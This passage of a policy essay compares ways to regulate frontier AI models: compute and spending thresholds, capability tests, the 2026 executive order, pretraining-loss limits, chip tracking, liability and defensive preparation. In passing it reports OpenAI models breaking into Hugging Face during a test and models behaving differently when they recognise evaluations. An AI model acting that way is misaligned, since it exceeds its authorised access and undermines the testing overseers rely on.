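China can regulate these developers before they release a model, but its main rules focus on content. Just Security explains that anyone, Chinese or foreign, who offers an AI model to the public in China must first submit it to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it meets strict content controls. The 2023 interim measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not set conditions for an American company that downloads the weights and runs them at home. Passing a review of political content is also little evidence that a model will refuse to help with hacking. DeepSeek and Z.ai have announced tests for dangerous abilities, but these are company policies.

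Beijing has also had reasons to encourage open release. The House committees quote an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and free weights win foreign users who might not trust a service hosted in China. But Beijing is reportedly considering export limits on China's most advanced models, and Uren expects it to become less comfortable with publishing them as they get better at hacking. Unlike any American measure against Chinese weights, such limits would apply before anyone had a copy.

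## Proposals to regulate companies, tested capabilities, hardware or uses

Training compute is one way to decide what to regulate. Legislators could also select developers by how much they spend, models by how they perform in tests, or customers by how many chips they rent. Or they could regulate what people do with models instead of the models themselves.

### Regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law for frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models. It could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or on compute. SB 53 has a revenue test, but only for companies that have already crossed its compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would remove the compute threshold. They compare their approach with American regulation of banks and insurers,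 whose products also change quickly.

OpenAI's o1-mini is their main example of a model that a compute threshold misses. It beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, yet it was almost certainly trained with too little compute to fall under SB 1047. A few months later its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects.

They also expect training compute to become harder to define. If a training run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts. If a model keeps learning after release, ordinary use might count as training. A model above the threshold might discover a better design, which the developer then uses to train a model below the threshold. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be a frontier model in one state but not in another.

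Spending is easier to verify, because companies already keep accounts and auditors check them. Suppose the threshold were $1 billion a year. Anthropic would reach it in about nine days at its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026. The law would then cover all its models, including mid-sized ones and any distilled from larger ones. It would also have covered OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which fell below both compute thresholds.

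A company-based law can regulate work that isn't tied to a released model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples include protecting secret training methods and watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. Such a law could also cover internal testing, which would have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

A spending test could miss small developers. At $2 per chip-hour, the chip time for the first public Stable Diffusion cost about $300,000. DeepSeek's reported chip time for V3 and R1 cost less than $6 million, although the company's total spending was certainly higher. If training costs keep falling at the rates estimated earlier, a company could match a frontier model two years later for a few million dollars. The test would therefore cover the company that first develops a dangerous ability but could miss those that reproduce it. It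 would also not cover a person who removes a small model's guardrails for less than $100.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept much of this, because their proposal is meant for new risks at the frontier, where they count only five to ten American companies. That is few enough for a regulator to know well. Their argument is much less useful for open-weight models, because duties imposed on a company don't affect the copies it has already released.

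The federal government has so far preferred promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the commitments include independent audits and protections against models accessing systems without authorization, and that President Trump plans a ten-person oversight board.

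A self-regulatory organization would be stricter. The industry would write the rules, a government agency would supervise the organization, and members could appeal to that agency and then to federal court. Lawfare describes a version, now under consideration in the executive branch, that would legally bind every frontier developer. The known objections are that the industry would capture the organization or that its rules would stifle competitors. It would also need to define a frontier developer, so someone would still have to choose a threshold.

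### Testing what a model can do

A capability test measures a model's abilities directly, whereas training compute only suggests them. In principle, a test would identify a dangerous 8-billion-parameter model as readily as a much larger one. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing centre, define frontier models by their dangerous abilities and keep the definition up to date. The European Commission can already designate a model below its compute threshold on similar grounds.

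But capability test results come late. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas a model's abilities appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. By the time testers have a finished model, the company has paid to train it and may already be using it internally. A rule that applies only after a bad test result can't require the company to have secured the model's weights in the months before.

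Tests can also underestimate a model's abilities. OpenAI's gpt-oss models scored far higher when the company let them reason for longer or removed their refusals. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects them to get better at recognizing tests. So although a high score is good evidence that a model has an ability, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one.

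Ball and Ramakrishnan also object that experts still disagree about which abilities and tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them, and that frontier regulation is partly meant to find that out. A law that applied only after a model had shown a clearly dangerous property would produce little evidence before then. This is a reason to keep spending or compute as the first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommended for compute.

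### Federal action on hacking ability

In 2026 the American government began acting on models' tested capabilities, without using a compute threshold. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own. The White House then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, according to CSIS. CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI.

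The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, made participation voluntary for developers. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model under development qualifies. They can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that it authorizes no compulsory licence or approval for new models.

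This definition could include the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and even a laptop-sized model if it were good enough at hacking. It leaves out a model that is dangerous only in biology. It also depends on developers volunteering, so the government gets no early access to a model from an uncooperative company or from DeepSeek. CAISI can still test Chinese open-weight models after publication, as it did with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but by then it can only warn people. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible.

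Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went beyond voluntary measures and issued an export control directive blocking access to Mythos and Fable for people who are not US citizens, CSIS reports. The directive covered two named models, so the government didn't have to define a class of dangerous ones. It could work because both models are hosted and Anthropic can refuse to serve a customer. A similar directive for GLM-5.3 would have had no effect on copies that people had already downloaded. Nationality is also a crude measure of danger, since such a rule shuts out a foreign hospital's security team along with a foreign attacker.

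In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group ARI alleges that the administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. ARI is campaigning for a federal law and has reason to stress the disorder. But the government's review of GPT-5.6 before its release in July suggests that a nominally voluntary process can put real pressure on developers. Officials who decide case by case can respond quickly to a surprising model, but developers cannot tell in advance what will trigger a response, and a company on good terms with the administration may fare better than its rivals.

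### Limiting pretraining loss

Some researchers want to slow development itself, which they call pacing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines this as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. It requires a measure of capability that works across companies, and in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

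log-perplexity = −average of log(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A lower score is better. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of 40% scores 0.92, and one that always gives it 50% scores 0.69. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for more recent models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted lines to OpenAI's data and found that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year.

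Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach roughly 0.70 to 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would not cross a limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

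Loss has a clear advantage over compute as a measure because it still shows how well a model predicts text when more efficient pre-training reduces the compute needed. If DeepSeek-V3 predicts text as well as Llama 3.1 405B, a loss limit would treat the two alike, despite the elevenfold difference in training compute. Loss is also available at the end of pre-training, before a developer has a finished model to test.

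Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. The first is that loss does not register reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives his figures, which use Anthropic's version of the combined capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 | 127 |
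| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. OpenAI's own data supports the objection. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pre-training. Similarly, DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning on a pre-trained model whose loss was already fixed.

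Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could, with almost no effort, make its loss figure worse without making its model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shares this concern and concludes that the system would need either good faith or skilled auditors with access to the training data and code. Larsen, Lifland and Westover expect auditors to notice flagrant cheating, but in other cases it may be unclear what counts as cheating.

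Kaplan's third objection is that developers who may not improve pre-training will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a model earns its rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another point from the same exchange, that companies could spend the waiting time on better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting build-up of unused improvements an overhang, which can let a company that leaves the agreement, or a thief who steals the methods, advance very quickly.

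Comparing loss between companies is an easier problem to solve. Models divide text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. OpenAI also measured its models on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data. They still favour a loss limit because they think a flawed standard would gain some time and companies could improve it. Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

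A loss limit would do little to regulate small models. They store fewer facts than large models and generally predict text less well, so a limit set near the frontier would rarely apply to them. It would also miss abilities gained after pre-training, such as the reasoning of the distilled R1 models, and fine-tuning a downloaded model does not change its original loss. Once a pre-trained model is published, anyone can measure its loss without relying on the developer's figures, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

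### Tracking chips and cloud customers

Large training runs need scarce equipment and a lot of electricity. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators can find the companies scaling up pre-training by tracking these resources, and can roughly predict what a run will produce. He warns that this approach weakens if progress no longer depends on ever-larger pre-training.

The simplest measure would require cloud companies to confirm the identity of anyone renting more than a set amount of computing and to report very large jobs. Governments could also keep a register of advanced chips and their owners. One proposal would add a check on a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

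These measures work well for very large runs. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations a year, so a run of 10^26 operations needs about 8,000 H100s for a year, and few customers rent that many. The table shows how many chips a developer would need to match a model trained with that run in later years, if methods improve at the two rates used earlier.

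| Years from now | Chips needed, 3-fold yearly fall | Chips needed, 6-fold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 1 | 2,700 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 890 | 220 |
| 3 | 300 | 37 |

To track that ability, a government would have to check ever-smaller customers, most of them universities and ordinary businesses. Faster chips would reduce the numbers further. Fine-tuning a small model takes one chip for a few hours and would never stand out.

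International proposals set thresholds ranging from 10^22 to 10^27 operations. At the strict end, a draft treaty published in 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would ban training above 10^24 operations and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-V3, and the monitored range would include the 8-billion-parameter model from the first section, Stable Diffusion and even the research models in *Deep Ignorance*. At the other end, the physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed a cap of 10^27, which is above Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0.

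A low threshold stays effective for longer but restricts far more harmless work. At the sixfold yearly rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take fewer than 10^24 in about 2.6 years and fewer than 10^22 in about 5.1 years. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. That would slow the decline, but research is much harder to detect than a data centre, and enforcing the rule would require intrusive supervision of scientists.

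Hardware checks remain useful after training because running a model also requires chips. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3 would have to rent them from a company that can investigate reports of misuse. Users can run a model that fits on a gaming card without renting chips from such a company.

### Laws on use and liability

Regulators can also prohibit harmful uses of a model however it was made, as the laws on sexual deepfakes partly do. Hacking a bank or making a biological weapon is already a crime, whichever model the offender used. Such a prohibition legally covers small models and private modifications, but to enforce it the police must find the offender, usually after the harm has occurred.

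Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on ordinary uses of AI often burden the economy more than rules on models, because every business that adopts AI has to comply. A hospital that uses a model to schedule appointments might need the same paperwork as one that uses it to choose treatments, unless the law carefully separates the two uses.

Liability gives developers a reason to test their models and maintain their guardrails without telling them exactly what to do. They might have to pay for harm that their carelessness made possible. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers choose to be certified by a private body, under government oversight, in return for protection from liability when customers misuse their models. This would encourage companies to accept inspection, but it would also remove a reason to prevent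 misuse beyond what the certificate requires, so its effect would depend heavily on how demanding the certifiers were.

The threat of a lawsuit can deter a company with money and a local office. If an uninsured start-up with $20 million in assets causes $1 billion in damage, its victims can recover at most 2% of their losses from it. A foreign developer may ignore a court judgment. It may be impossible to identify who removed a model's guardrails, and the model's original developer can argue that someone else's change caused the harm.

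### Preparing before an ability spreads

The first AI model with a dangerous ability is usually expensive and comes from one of a few companies, and cheaper models follow. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before such an ability reaches private computers an adaptation buffer. She argues that trying to stop the spread would require ever more intrusive control as costs fall, and that society should instead use the buffer to strengthen its defences.

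The June executive order does some of this for software. It sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which repairs to distribute first. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Early access lets selected defenders look for flaws before a model is widely available. Once an organization installs a repair, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw against it with any model, including a privately modified one.

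The buffer can be short, since open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only about half a year. Suppose an open model matches a new hacking ability after six months. If testers take two months to recognize the ability and software makers take three to repair the flaws it exposes, users have one month to install the repairs. Large companies might manage that, but a small hospital with old equipment might not. The six months begin whether or not anyone has noticed the ability, so there is a strong reason to test frontier models early and report the results.

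A vaccine, the biological equivalent of a software fix, can take years to develop. Screening DNA orders is a quicker defence. A company that makes DNA can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer is a genuine laboratory. This makes it harder to turn written instructions into a physical weapon, wherever the instructions came from. Screening protects well only if nearly all suppliers take part, and it can't stop an attacker who doesn't need to order DNA. Better outbreak detection and stocks of protective equipment would also help against natural diseases, so they would be worth some of their cost even if no AI model ever posed this threat.

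The table compares the alternatives by type of model. The last column covers a model that someone fine-tunes and runs on their own hardware.

| Measure | Closed frontier | Large open-weight | Small open-weight | Privately fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for large companies | Cover all models and internal use | Work before release, if the developer is within reach | Cover only those from large companies | No effect |
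| Capability tests | Can lead to changes or withdrawal | Can stop a release, then only warn | Can stop a release, then only warn | Nobody submits the model |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Slows pre-training, misses later gains | Same, if the developer agrees | Rarely applies | No effect |
| Chip and cloud checks | Strong for the largest runs | Cover large training runs and most hosting | Weak | No effect |
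| Liability and laws on use | Strong against the company | Weak against foreign developers | Depend on finding the user | Depend on finding the user |
| Software repair and DNA screening | Help | Help | Help | Help |
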